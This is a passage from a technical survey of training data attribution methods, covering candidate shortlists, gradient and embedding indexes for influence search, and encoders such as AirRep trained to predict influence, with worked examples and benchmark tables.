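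Each image missing from the shortlist also has to be replaced by one from further down the ranking. If the shortlist contained every second image in the full ranking, selecting 500 images would mean going down to rank 1,000, and selecting 4,000 would mean going down to rank 8,000, where the images may have much less influence. In practice the shortlist would probably include a smaller share of the lower-ranked images, because it has only 10,000 places.

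The results for full scoring show roughly how quickly influence falls with rank. Relative to the random baseline, removing the top 500 images raises the loss by 2.3, removing the top 1,000 raises it by 3.6, and removing the top 4,000 raises it by about 7.2. The second 500 images therefore add 1.3, and each later 500 adds about 0.6 on average. Images ranked 1,001 to 4,000 matter less individually, but together they account for about half of the effect of removing all 4,000.

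The right length for a shortlist therefore depends on its purpose. A shortlist of 10,000 seems long enough to find several hundred images that shaped a picture. Wang and colleagues also mention paying the people whose work went into the training data. A payment scheme would need a longer shortlist because it would have to account for the thousands of images with small effects. A simple check is to double the shortlist for a few queries and see whether the selected images change.

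### What recall would have added

Wang and colleagues had scored every training image for the 110 queries, so they could have calculated recall, as Guo and colleagues did for FastIF, but they reported average precision instead. For each image in AbU+'s top 500, they calculated what share of the images in the DINO ranking, down to and including that image, belong to the top 500. The average of these shares was 0.37.

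That figure sets a minimum for recall. Any top-500 image outside DINO's first 10,000 contributes less than 500/10,000, or 0.05, to the average, and an image inside them contributes at most 1. An average of 0.37 therefore requires at least a third of the top 500 to be on the shortlist. A random shortlist of this size would contain 8.5% of them.

The retraining results suggest that recall was well above this minimum. If the shortlist contained only every second image, its best 1,000 would be half of the top 2,000. Assuming that individual effects add up, removing those 1,000 would raise the loss by about 2.4 above random, but the measured rise was 3.6.

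But AbU+ may also overrate some of the images that DINO leaves out, as the full ranking may have done for FastIF. Retraining can't distinguish this from high recall, because it measures only the total effect of the images removed. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) similarly notes that its own removal test doesn't show which images each method selects. Looking at the top results doesn't resolve the question either. For a generated picture of a skateboarder, every method in that paper returned skateboarding scenes, including encoders that use only visual similarity and did relatively poorly in the removal test.

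Recall counts a missing image as a loss even if its replacement is just as influential, but it can reveal failures on individual queries that an average hides. If the shortlist had missed everything important for five of the 110 queries, the average effect of removing 500 images would have fallen by only about 0.1, half the standard error. Reporting recall for each query would have shown those five failures without further retraining.

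### A reference ranking inside a shortlist

Wang and colleagues also applied AbU+ to Stable Diffusion v1.4, a much larger image generator. They treated LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, as its training set. They could not feasibly retrain the model or score the whole collection. Scoring 100,000 images took 15 hours per query, so scoring 400 million would take about 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years, on one GPU.

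They therefore retrieved 100,000 neighbours for each test query from a CLIP index and scored only those. They used the resulting ranking as the "ground truth" for judging how well different encoders predict influence. The 100,000 candidates thus stood in for the full training set, although they are only 0.025% of it.

This evaluation can show that an encoder puts the candidates in the wrong order, but not that an influential image is missing from them, because only the candidates were scored and ranked. The CLIP search would therefore have perfect recall against this reference ranking however many influential images it missed. FastIF's correlations with full scoring have the same limitation. On MSCOCO, by contrast, the reference ranking for the 110 test queries covered every training image.

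The omission could matter, because the most influential images for Stable Diffusion often didn't look like the query. For the prompt "a lunar sage with his magical owls", the generated image contained no owls, but AbU+'s top results were mostly pictures of owls. Among the 100,000 candidates, DINO's ranking had an average precision of 0.048 for finding AbU+'s top 4,000, compared with about 0.04 for a random order. Ranking by CLIP similarity between captions scored 0.123. On MSCOCO, DINO scored 0.49 on the equivalent test. A DINO shortlist that works well for one model might therefore work badly for another.

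DINO's poor result may be partly due to how the candidates were chosen. If CLIP had already selected images that look like the query, the remaining differences in appearance would be small and would predict less. The AbU+ scores, which serve as ground truth, are also uncertain at this scale. Wang and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that the accuracy of these scores remains hard to verify.

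Scoring a random sample from the rest of LAION would give some idea of what the CLIP search missed. A sample of 100,000 would take another 15 hours per query, and each image in it would represent about 4,000 others. If one scored high enough to enter the reference's top 4,000, the best estimate would be that the shortlist had missed about 4,000 such images, as many as the reference list contains. If none did, the shortlist could still have missed a thousand or more.

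## Searching stored gradients and representations with an index

The shortlists described so far use one measure to pick candidates and another to score them. An index of gradients can do both, because many influence scores are dot products between a vector for the query and one for each training example. Garima and colleagues proposed such an index in a short appendix in 2020 but didn't test it. Researchers later built such indexes for image generators and language models. The largest index covered here holds about 11 billion pieces of text, but it stores ordinary embeddings instead of gradients, so its scores measure only similarity.

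### Letting the search compute the score

Garima and colleagues' score multiplies the gradient dot product at each of several checkpoints (saved stages of training) by the step size and adds the results. This sum equals a single dot product of longer vectors, so an index can store each example's gradients end to end as one vector.

Suppose there are two checkpoints, with step sizes of 0.1 and 0.01. The query's gradients are (1, 2) and (3, 0), and a training example's are (2, 1) and (1, 1). The score is 0.1 × 4 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.43. The index multiplies the training example's gradients by the step sizes and stores them as one vector, (0.2, 0.1, 0.01, 0.01). Its dot product with the query's joined vector, (1, 2, 3, 0), is also 0.43.

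Real gradients are too long to store, so the proposal allows compressing them with a random projection. Each of the d stored numbers is a randomly weighted sum of all the gradient's entries, with the same weights for every example. On average, the dot product of two compressed vectors equals that of the original gradients, and its random error shrinks as d grows. With d = 4,096, three checkpoints and four bytes a number, each example takes 49 kilobytes, and a million examples take 49 gigabytes.

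Some compact forms of a gradient don't work in an index. For one input to a fully connected layer, the gradient is a column times a row, like (p − y)hᵀ in the output layer, so storing only the column and the row would save space. The score would then be the product of two dot products, but a nearest-neighbour library computes only one. Joining the column and the row into one vector would add the two similarities instead of multiplying them. A training example whose error is orthogonal to the query's should score 0, but the joined vector could still give it a high score if the inputs were similar.

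Garima and colleagues therefore compress the column and the row separately, multiply the compressed column by the compressed row, and store the resulting small table as one vector. For d = 4,096, the table has 64 rows and 64 columns.

An index of compressed gradients combines retrieval and scoring in one step. It uses the influence score itself as the proxy, so the only proxy error left comes from compression. It also ranks every training example, at least if the search is exact. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) warn in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* that scoring only a subset of the training data, as FastIF does, may bias the results and attribute a model's errors to the wrong examples.

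The index still requires a gradient pass over the training set. Hu and colleagues divide the work into a cache stage, which computes and stores the training vectors, and an attribute stage, which compares them with a query. They regard the cache stage as the bottleneck because the attribute stage is ordinary vector search, and fast methods for that already exist.

### Where the curvature goes

The full influence score, g(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example), is also a dot product once H⁻¹ has multiplied either gradient, because H is symmetric. Hu and colleagues multiply the training gradients, so a new query needs only its own gradient. Schioppa and colleagues point out that this just moves the work to building the index.

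Multiplying the query instead leaves the stored gradients unchanged, so a user can try a different curvature estimate without rebuilding the store. The multiplication is fast with compressed gradients, because H then has only as many rows as the compressed vector has entries. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source attribution library that multiplies the query when scoring by dot product. The library needs a different procedure for cosine similarity, which divides each dot product by the lengths of both vectors.

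Bergson's *Gradient Preprocessing* guide explains that cosine similarity requires multiplying both the query and training gradients by H^(−1/2), a matrix that gives H⁻¹ when applied twice, before scaling them to unit length. This multiplication is often called whitening, and TrackStar does it too. Suppose H⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, so H^(−1/2) has diagonal entries 1 and 2. The query's gradient is (1, 1). One training example is an exact copy of the query, and the other has gradient (0, 1).

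- If H⁻¹ multiplies only the query, the query becomes (1, 4). After scaling the training gradients to unit length, the copy scores 5/√2 = 3.54 and the other example scores 4, so the copy comes second.
- If H^(−1/2) multiplies both sides, the query and its copy both become (1, 2), and the other example becomes (0, 2). The copy has a cosine of 1 and the other example has 0.89.

H^(−1/2) exists as a real matrix only if the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction, which isn't guaranteed for a neural network. Attribution systems usually avoid the problem by estimating H from products of gradients, which can't give negative curvature, and adding a small constant.

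Whitening both sides may also suit a compressed index better, even for inner products. Suppose gradients typically have a first entry of about 10 and a second of about 1, with curvatures of 100 and 1. A query of (10, 1) becomes (0.1, 1) after multiplication by H⁻¹. If the index stores each entry of a training gradient with an error of 0.5, the first entry's error changes the score by 0.05 and the second's by 0.5. But product quantisation fits its patterns to the stored vectors, so it mostly reduces error in the larger first entry. After whitening, both entries are about 1, and equal errors in them change the score equally.

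### When rescoring still helps

Random compression adds noise to every score. For two gradients of unit length that are nearly at right angles, the typical error in their dot product is about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions after compression. With d = 4,096, the error is about 0.016.

Suppose a training set contains one influential example whose true cosine with the query is 0.03 and a million unrelated examples whose true cosine is 0. Noise would lift about 27,000 of the unrelated examples above 0.03. A shortlist of 1,000 would probably miss the influential example, and rescoring the shortlist with full gradients couldn't recover it. With d = 65,536, the typical error is 0.004, and practically none of the unrelated examples would reach 0.03. An example with a true cosine of 0.03 would still rank below one with a true cosine of 0.02 about 4% of the time, but rescoring would correct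 their order.

In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues stored GPT-2 small's training gradients at several sizes using LoGRA, an earlier method that keeps each compressed gradient whole and corrects for curvature. The correlation with retrained models was 0.312 with a 575-gibibyte store, 0.214 with 144 gibibytes and 0.137 with 36. EK-FAC, which used uncompressed gradients, reached 0.394. Rescoring the top few thousand results with EK-FAC should therefore improve their order, especially if the store is small.

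For a large model, computing gradients for a shortlist takes minutes. Li and colleagues needed about 180 hours on two GPUs to compute gradients for 3.8 million examples with a 70-billion-parameter model, or 0.17 seconds per example. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would take just under three minutes, plus the time for the query's curvature calculation.

### Distance, cosine and inner product

Nearest-neighbour libraries can rank vectors by distance, cosine or inner product, and the rankings can differ. For the query q = (1, 0) and the training gradients a = (1, 0.1) and b = (5, 5), distance and cosine rank a first, while inner product ranks b first.

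| | a = (1, 0.1) | b = (5, 5) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from q | 0.1 | 6.4 | a |
| Cosine with q | 0.995 | 0.707 | a |
| Inner product with q | 1 | 5 | b |

If influence is the gradient dot product, b has five times as much influence as a. An index that ranks by distance would return a before b, and in a large collection it might never return b.

As with FastIF's representations, long vectors lose out because the squared distance, ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2(q · x), also depends on the length of x. A simple trick removes this effect. Let M be the length of the longest stored vector. Add one more coordinate to each stored vector, equal to √(M² − ‖x‖²), and add a 0 to the query. Every stored vector now has length M, and the inner products haven't changed, because the new coordinate is multiplied by 0. The squared distance becomes

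‖q‖² + M² − 2(q · x)

so the smallest distance now goes with the largest inner product. In the example, M² is 50, and the stored vectors become (1, 0.1, 7.0) and (5, 5, 0). Their squared distances from (1, 0, 0) are 49 and 41, so b is now the nearer one.

This works for exact search, but a few very long gradients can make it unreliable for approximate search. Suppose the query and nearly all the training gradients have length 1, and one outlier has length 100. The squared distances to the ordinary examples all lie between 9,999 and 10,003. These distances differ by less than 0.05%, and the rounding errors in a compressed index could easily hide differences that small.

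Faiss allows an inverted file to use inner products directly. This avoids the extra coordinate, but the search can miss unusually long vectors. A cluster's centre is the average of its members, so one long vector among thousands of short ones barely moves it, and the search may skip the cluster that contains the most influential example. Keeping the longest 1% of vectors in a separate list and scanning that list for every query would avoid this, since a small number of vectors cause most of the difficulty.

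### Unit length and harmful examples

Scaling every gradient to unit length makes inner product, cosine and Euclidean distance rank neighbours in the same order. The inner product then equals the cosine, and the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. Scaling also makes approximate search easier, because all the vectors have the same length.

But it also changes the ranking, as it did for Pezeshkpour and colleagues' classifiers. In the example above, b drops from first place to second. The Bergson guide recommends inner products when a larger gradient indicates stronger relevance, and cosines when gradient sizes differ for other reasons, such as text length. A program can store each gradient's length and multiply it back in after the search, but this only reorders the examples the search returned.

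A nearest-neighbour search also finds only one end of the ranking. In Garima and colleagues' sign convention, helpful examples have large positive inner products with the query gradient q and harmful ones have large negative inner products, so a search for q would return the harmful ones last. Searching the same index with −q reverses the sign of every inner product, which puts the most harmful examples first. To rank influence regardless of sign, a program can run both searches and merge the lists by absolute score. Bergson's search function has an option to return the lowest-scoring examples.

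Garima and colleagues' classifier of Wikipedia articles shows what a search with −q would add. The model correctly classified a test article about Manuel Azaña, a Spanish president, as being about an office holder. The most harmful training articles were about artists with some connection to politics, including Mikołaj Rej, a Polish poet and politician, and an Irish musician whose father was a politician. These articles had taught the model to associate politics with artists.

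The same trick makes no sense for an index of embeddings. The text least similar to an article about a president might be a recipe or a page of code, and there is no reason to expect that it harmed the model's answer. FastIF's results suggest that many harmful examples are close to the query in representation but have a different label, so an embedding index returns them mixed in with the helpful ones.

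### DMin: a gradient index for image generators

Lin, Lao and Zhao (2024), in *DMin*, built the kind of index that Garima and colleagues had proposed, for diffusion models with up to two billion parameters. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an image generator, on 9,288 captioned images from six collections. Their influence score sums gradient dot products over several noise levels of the final model, whereas Garima and colleagues used several checkpoints. The score has no curvature term.

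At five noise levels, the gradients for a single image take up 37 gigabytes, and those for the whole training set would take up 339 terabytes. An ordinary random projection to 4,096 numbers would need a matrix of more than 29 terabytes. DMin uses a cheaper compression:

1. Scale the gradient to unit length.
2. Add zeros to the end until its length divides evenly by v, the number of values to keep.
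3. Shuffle the entries, using the same random order for every example.
4. Flip the sign of about half of them, again using the same choice every time.
5. Split the result into v groups and add up the entries in each group.

The program only has to store the order and the signs, which take less than 8 gigabytes. With v = 4,096, an image needs 80 kilobytes for all five noise levels, and the training set needs 726 megabytes. Lin and colleagues join each image's five vectors end to end and put the result in an HNSW graph index.

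With these settings, comparing a query with all the stored vectors took 9.9 seconds. The index returned the top five in 0.009 seconds and the top 100 in 0.13 seconds. These times presumably exclude computing the query's gradient, since several passes through a model of this size would take much longer than 0.009 seconds.

The speed-up is not very useful at this scale. An exact comparison needs only about 190 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in a fraction of a second if the vectors are in memory. Most of the 9.9 seconds must therefore be overhead, probably from loading files. Computing the gradients took 330 GPU-hours, and the index would save that much time only after about 120,000 queries.

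Retraining such a large model for each query was impractical, so Lin and colleagues measured a detection rate instead. They generated images from captions in one collection, such as flowers, and counted how many of the top k training images came from the same collection. The table gives the results for the fully fine-tuned model with v = 4,096.

| Collection (training images) | Top 5, exact | Top 5, index | Top 50, exact | Top 50, index |
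|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers (162) | 94.9% | 92.8% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Lego sets (40) | 55.3% | 61.3% | 19.1% | 20.3% |
| Magic cards (1,541) | 98.8% | 98.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% |

The similar rates don't show that the index found the same images as the exact search. With 1,541 magic cards to choose from, two lists of 50 could contain only magic cards and still have none in common. Recall against the exact search would have been easy to calculate, since both rankings were available. Using the detection rate also means assuming that the most influential images come from the query's own collection, so a method gets no credit for finding influence from anywhere else.

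The index sometimes beats exact scoring, but tests by Lin and colleagues make it unlikely that approximation is the reason. In a version of the model where only small add-on matrices were trainable, the detection rate for the top 50 on Lego queries was 23.1% with exact scoring and 28.0% with the least thorough index settings. It levelled off at 30.9% with more thorough settings. Lin and colleagues suggest that approximate search does better because it captures a broader and more representative set of neighbours. If so, a more thorough search should have moved the rate towards 23.1%, but it moved further away. The index may have been ranking by a slightly different measure, such as distance between vectors whose lengths were no longer exactly equal after compression.

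Scaling gradients to unit length made a much larger difference than either compression or the index. For an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, it raised the top-five detection rate from 13% to 89% for flowers and from 0% to 56% for Lego sets. With Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and the add-on matrices, the rate hardly changed for flowers but rose from 26% to 61% for Lego sets. Without scaling, a few very large gradients had apparently dominated the rankings.

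Lin and colleagues ran one removal test, on a small model that generates handwritten digits. They took the 500 generated digits with the thickest strokes, found the top 1,000 training images for each, and removed all 14,562 distinct images, about a quarter of the training set. After retraining, the model generated thinner digits. This shows that the selected images affected stroke thickness, but removing the same number of images chosen simply for their thick strokes would probably have had the same effect.

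### An 808-gigabyte index of training text

Guide Labs, an interpretability company, built an index at the scale of pretraining data for the language model Steerling-8B. The index finds the training text most similar to any part of the model's output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this search as "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

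Madsen and colleagues divided the corpus of about 1.5 trillion tokens into about 11 billion chunks. A separate encoder had already produced an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each chunk when they labelled the corpus by topic, so the index needed no extra passes over the text. The embeddings would fill 45 terabytes at full precision. They used an inverted file with product quantisation, which reduced each embedding from 4,096 bytes to 64.

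The index takes up 808 gigabytes. The codes account for 704, and most of the rest is probably ID numbers for the chunks. The index is still too large for the machine's memory, so it stays on disk and the program loads only the 16 clusters that each search scans. If there were a million clusters of equal size, for example, each search would read about 176,000 codes, or 11 megabytes.

Madsen and colleagues tested the index by using the embeddings of 1,000 of its chunks as queries. The chunk itself was among the top ten results in 96.8% of cases. They call this figure recall@10, but it measures how often the search finds one particular vector, not how many of the ten true nearest neighbours it finds.

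A chunk is also much easier to find from its own embedding than from a new query. The index stores each chunk in the cluster whose centre is nearest to its embedding. A search with that same embedding starts in that cluster, so scanning 16 clusters instead of one makes no difference. A new query's neighbours may lie in clusters that the search doesn't scan, and the test can't detect those misses.

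Compression causes fewer errors in this test too. The chunk's true distance from the query is zero, so it drops out of the top ten only if rounding makes at least ten other chunks look closer. A new query might have hundreds of neighbours at almost the same distance, and small errors would reorder them. The test may be too strict in one respect, because identical copies could push a passage that occurs dozens of times on the web out of the top ten.

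The test leaves out a step that real queries go through. The index contains embeddings from the encoder, but a query starts as Steerling-8B's internal representation of its output. A small neural network, trained for this purpose, converts that representation into the encoder's format. If the conversion puts the query in the wrong place, the index will return the wrong neighbours even when the search itself works correctly.

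A better test would use real outputs as queries and compare the results with an exact search. Madsen and colleagues kept all the embeddings at two bytes per number, 22.5 terabytes in total. Reading them once at 5 gigabytes per second would take about 75 minutes, and a single pass could serve all 1,000 test queries. This test would measure the index error, but measuring how many influential chunks the search misses would also require influence scores for at least a sample of the corpus.

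### Scanning every stored gradient

Li and colleagues instead made the stored gradients small enough to compare a query with all of them in *LoRIF*. LoGRA's compressed gradient for each layer is a table of numbers. LoRIF approximates this table by a column times a row and stores only those. A 64-by-64 table has 4,096 entries, while the column and row together have 128.

This loses a lot of detail. The column and row kept only 30% to 38% of the table's squared size in GPT-2 small, depending on the type of layer, and 55% to 74% in Apertus-70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. But the space saved allows a much larger table, and Li and colleagues found that using a larger table improved the scores more than storing a small one more accurately did.

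LoRIF was tested on the fine-tuning data of two models, with 2.2 million examples for OLMo-3-7B and 3.8 million for Apertus-70B. The last column of the table gives scores on a version of the tail-patch test that trains on all the top-ranked examples in a single step. Scores for the two models aren't comparable, because the training steps were different.

| Model and method | Stored data (GiB) | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
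|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, representation similarity | 17 | 7 seconds | 0.14% |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGRA | 1,639 | 13 minutes | 0.55% |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, smaller store | 81 | 36 seconds | 0.50% |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, larger store | 647 | 8 minutes | 0.99% |
| Apertus-70B, LoGRA | 1,815 | 18 minutes | 0.18% |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, smaller store | 334 | 4 minutes | 0.26% |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, larger store | 1,335 | 14 minutes | 0.39% |

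The smaller Apertus store takes 0.22 seconds per query in a batch of 1,000, with no index error. A single query would take much longer, because the program still has to read the whole store. In a timing test on GPT-2 small, LoGRA spent 96% of its time loading gradients, so one query would have taken nearly as long as the whole batch.

LoRIF's format also makes it hard to add an approximate index later. Comparing two gradients means multiplying two dot products for each layer, a form that Garima and colleagues found unsuitable for nearest-neighbour search. Multiplying the columns and rows back out would solve this, but it would increase the smaller Apertus store from 334 gibibytes to about 7,000.

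LoRIF took 200 hours to prepare its larger Apertus store and 14 minutes to search it for a batch of queries. LoGRA's preparation took 180 hours, so LoRIF's faster searches make up the extra 20 hours after about 295 batches. With the smaller store, this takes only 25 batches.

### Choosing a search in Bergson

Bergson supports both exhaustive and approximate search, and is exact by default. It compares the query with every stored gradient unless it is given a Faiss configuration, and even then the default index type, "Flat", does an exact search. The suggested alternatives include an inverted file with 1,024 clusters. Since Bergson scans ten clusters by default, each search would cover about 1% of the gradients. Product quantisation is another option. To save memory, the library can also leave the index on disk or split it into parts.

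Bergson can also score each training gradient against queries prepared in advance and then discard it, according to its *Gradient Collection* guide. This is much like Grosse and colleagues' query batching. It avoids both compression and index error, but every new set of queries requires another pass over the data. Quirke and colleagues recommend a reusable store when there are many queries.

Their accuracy tests suggest that index error is often a minor concern. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared each method's scores with the results of 400 retrained models. The rank correlation was 0.184 for TrackStar with compressed gradients and 0.257 for EK-FAC with full gradients. MAGIC, which traces the effect of each example back through the entire training run, reached 0.983. None of these tests used an approximate search, so the low correlations come from the scores themselves.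 For users of compressed gradients, better vectors will often improve accuracy more than a better index.

### When an approximate index is worth its error

Every gradient index needs the same pass over the training data, so an approximate search saves time only on queries. With a few thousand examples, as in *DMin*, the saving is too small to justify any loss of accuracy. With a few million, an index may be worth using if a researcher runs one query at a time and would otherwise wait several minutes for each result. Hundreds of queries submitted together can share one exhaustive scan instead.

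For larger stores, exhaustive search becomes slow even in batches. Reading the 87 terabytes of gradients that Chang and colleagues stored for C4 would take nearly five hours at 5 gigabytes a second. An index could reduce this to seconds, but gradients may be harder to index than text embeddings. Each stored gradient has 65,536 numbers, 64 times as many as Guide Labs' embeddings, and the differences in score between influential examples can be small. The 96.8% result for text embeddings is therefore weak evidence of how well an index of gradients would do.

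A search for every planted example behind an answer needs the full scan, whatever the size of the store. For other purposes, a user can measure the index error by comparing the index's results with exact searches for a sample of real queries. The sample should include searches with −q, because the most harmful examples may be in different clusters from the most helpful ones, so recall could differ between the two. If recall is too low, the index can scan more clusters or return several thousand candidates instead of a hundred, and the program can then compare those candidates with the query using the original stored vectors. For vectors of 65,536 numbers at four bytes each, checking 1,000 candidates means reading 262 megabytes.

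## Encoders trained to predict influence

A better index can't reduce proxy error, so several groups have changed the embedding instead. They train an encoder so that a query's nearest neighbours are the examples that influenced it most. Searching these embeddings takes no longer than searching any others of the same size, but examples of influence to train on are hard to find. AirRep, a text encoder, learns from the results of thousands of small training runs. An image encoder by Wang and colleagues learns from AbU+ scores, and Influcoder, another text encoder, learns from cosines between gradients.

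All three encoders predict influence better than the general encoders they started from, at least on data like their training data. But their developers used them to produce final rankings and did not test them as a first stage before influence scoring.

### AirRep: learning from training runs

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, started AirRep from GTE-Small, a general text encoder with 30 million parameters and embeddings of 384 numbers. They collected its training data as follows:

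1. Set aside 100,000 examples for training and 10,000 as queries.
2. Draw 100 random subsets of 1,000 training examples each.
3. Fine-tune a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on each subset.
4. Measure the loss of all 100 models on every query.
5. Repeat the whole procedure 100 times, for a total of 10,000 fine-tuned models.

For each query, they subtract the average loss of the 100 models, divide by the variance and reverse the sign. A high value, r, means that the subset helped with this query more than most subsets did. AirRep gives each subset a score f, and the training tries to put these scores in the same order as the measured values. For each pair in which subset i helped more than subset j, the loss is

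−w log σ(fᵢ − fⱼ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is close to zero when fᵢ is well above fⱼ and large when the order is wrong. The weight w is the difference rᵢ − rⱼ, capped at 5, so clear differences count for more. If the difference is below 0.1, w is zero, because chance variation in training could easily have reversed the order.

These labels don't depend on the approximations behind the influence formula, but each one applies to a whole subset rather than a single example. The encoder has to learn which examples made a subset helpful by comparing thousands of subsets.

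Collecting the data took 160 GPU-hours and training the encoder took about 40. At the speed Sun and colleagues measured for LoGRA, the compressed-gradient method, LoGRA could process about 17 million examples in those 200 GPU-hours. AirRep therefore saves compute only on a very large training set or when researchers use it repeatedly. A version trained on about 100,000 examples instead of ten million began to save compute beyond 475,000 examples, but it only matched a weak setting of LoGRA with short vectors.

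### The linear datamodeling score

The main test of AirRep was the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well a method predicts the results of training on different subsets. The experimenters train the model on each of 100 random subsets and record its loss on a query. The method predicts how much each subset should help, usually by adding up the scores of its members. The LDS for that query is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of the subsets, and the overall score is the average over all queries. Scores in the table are multiplied by 100, so a perfect score is 100.

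| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small, before AirRep's training | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 26.80 | 7.65 |
| TF-IDF | 2.52 | 7.24 | 5.24 | 24.94 | 9.98 |
| LoGRA, best setting | 19.75 | 12.38 | 14.88 | 26.82 | 18.45 |
| AirRep | 21.11 | 22.58 | 15.14 | 46.08 | 26.23 |

The first three datasets are collections of instructions with answers, and SafeRLHF contains safe and unsafe answers to questions. GTE-Small's average of 7.65 comes almost entirely from SafeRLHF, where it did as well as LoGRA. It barely predicted influence on the other three. SafeRLHF may be easier because similar text there often has the same safety label. In a separate test, GTE-Small's top result had the same label as the query 90.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% for AirRep and 83.2% for LoGRA.

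An encoder with a low LDS may still make a good shortlist. On FLAN, which mixes 66 language tasks, GTE-Small had an LDS of only 0.92, but its top result came from the query's own task 51% of the time. This is probably because the LDS adds up the scores of every example in a subset, and nearly all of them have little to do with the query. Small, meaningless differences among hundreds of irrelevant examples can outweigh a few good matches. These differences matter much less for a shortlist, which uses only the top of the ranking.

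A high LDS is also weak evidence that a method ranks the right individual examples first. If 100 subsets of 1,000 examples are drawn from a training set of 100,000, each example appears in only one subset on average. We can then learn little about any one example from the measured losses, but we can learn which kinds of data help. AirRep seems to have learned to recognise those kinds. Its top result came from the query's own FLAN task 86% of the time, though it was never given the task labels.

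### Why attention pooling is more than a neighbour search

AirRep scores a subset by a weighted average of its members' scores. If sᵢ is the inner product of the query's embedding with that of example i, the subset's score is

f = Σ αᵢsᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(|sᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(|sⱼ|)

Attention pooling gives most of the weight to the examples with the largest scores, positive or negative. If one subset has scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, and another has four scores of 0.6, their plain averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so the second subset ranks higher. With attention, the 2 gets a weight of 0.71, so the first subset scores 1.42, while the second still scores 0.6.

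A nearest-neighbour index can't compute this score. With a plain average, a program could combine each subset's embeddings into one vector in advance and compare it with any query by a single inner product. But attention weights change with the query, so no single stored vector can represent the subset. Each example's contribution also depends on the rest of its subset, because the weights must sum to 1.

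An ordinary inner-product search is still enough to rank individual examples. Within a fixed set, an example's contribution is proportional to s × exp(|s|), where s is the inner product. This always rises with s, so ranking by either gives the same order. An index of AirRep embeddings therefore returns the right candidates, but without the benefit of the pooling that helped AirRep reach 26.23.

Sun and colleagues also trained a version that used a plain average. It scored 19.82, well above GTE-Small's 7.65 but only slightly above LoGRA's 18.45. They report that training with attention also improves the embeddings themselves, so AirRep's embeddings may do somewhat better than 19.82 in an ordinary search. Adding attention to GTE-Small or LoGRA without further training made little difference.

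### AirRep on pretraining data

AirRep learned from fine-tuning, but shortlists are most useful for pretraining corpora, which are much larger. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own attribution method on models they had pretrained themselves. For a model with 286 million parameters, the LDS (again times 100) was 10.1 for GTE, 11.1 for the ready-made AirRep and 11.3 for LoGRA. Retraining AirRep for the task raised its score to 14.1. Models with 537 million and 897 million parameters showed the same pattern. So most of the benefit disappeared when the encoder was applied to a new kind of training, and returned only after retraining. Dagli and colleagues could not finish the test with either version of AirRep on their 1.38-billion-parameter model, and estimated that it would take more than 100 hours.

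They also tested whether AirRep responds to what a model has learned or only to the text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on web text with copies of mathematics problems mixed in, then used the same problems as queries. The ready-made AirRep found the planted copy for 89.8% of the problems the model had memorised and 94.2% of those it had not. If AirRep tracked the effect of training, it should have done better on the memorised problems.

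AirRep's design partly explains this result. AirRep receives only the text, so it gives a passage the same embedding whether or not a particular model learned anything from it. Finding exact copies is useful for a shortlist, and the influence step can then reject copies that had no effect. But the result gives no evidence that AirRep finds influential passages with different wording.

### An image encoder trained on a shortlist

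Wang and colleagues trained their encoder by distillation, in which a fast model, the student, learns to reproduce the output of a slow method, the teacher. The teacher was AbU+, applied to the 10,000 nearest DINO neighbours of each of 5,000 generated images. In the student, a small network combines DINO's features of an image and CLIP's features of its caption into one embedding. Only this network needs training, which took about one GPU-hour once the AbU+ scores were available.

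The training uses ranks instead of raw scores. The most influential of the 10,000 neighbours gets a target π of 0.0001, the 2,000th gets 0.2 and the last gets 1. The student predicts the rank as

p = σ(a × cosine + b)

where the cosine compares the embeddings of the query and the training image, and a and b are numbers learned in training. The loss is

−π log p − (1 − π) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals π. Because p depends only on the cosine, sorting images by cosine also sorts them by predicted rank, and an ordinary index can do the search.

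The other losses Wang and colleagues tried had drawbacks. Minimising the squared error in the rank worked poorly. A loss that splits the ranks into ten bands was about as accurate as the one they chose, but it needs several cosines for each image, which rules out a simple index. Predicting the raw AbU+ scores gave an average precision of only 0.009 for finding AbU+'s top 1,000 images, compared with 0.724 for predicting ranks.

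That figure includes a correction for how they chose the training data. An encoder trained only on DINO neighbours learns to rank images that already resemble the query. In a real search it must also rank the other 108,000 or so training images, which it hasn't been trained to do, so it could place some unrelated images near the top. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues drew 10% of the training images at random from outside the neighbour set and gave them all the worst possible rank, which raised average precision from 0.709 to 0.724. Larger shares of random images lowered it, probably because the encoder then spent too much of its training on easy distinctions.

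The worst rank is a guess, since AbU+ never scored those images for the query. It will be nearly right for most of them, but any influential image that DINO missed gets the same label. Even if 1,000 of the 108,000 were influential, fewer than 1% of the random draws would be mislabelled. But the missed images never get a correct label for that query, so the training never directly teaches the encoder that an image unlike the query can influence it.

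The encoder can still learn this indirectly, since the caption features may help it find images that have the right content but look different. The final test covered the full training set, so the encoder was penalised for missing images even when DINO had missed them too.

Wang and colleagues then removed the images the encoder ranked highest and retrained the generator, as they had for AbU+. The table gives the increase in loss on the query relative to the original model, in thousandths.

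| Images removed | Random | Same features before training | Trained encoder | AbU+ on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
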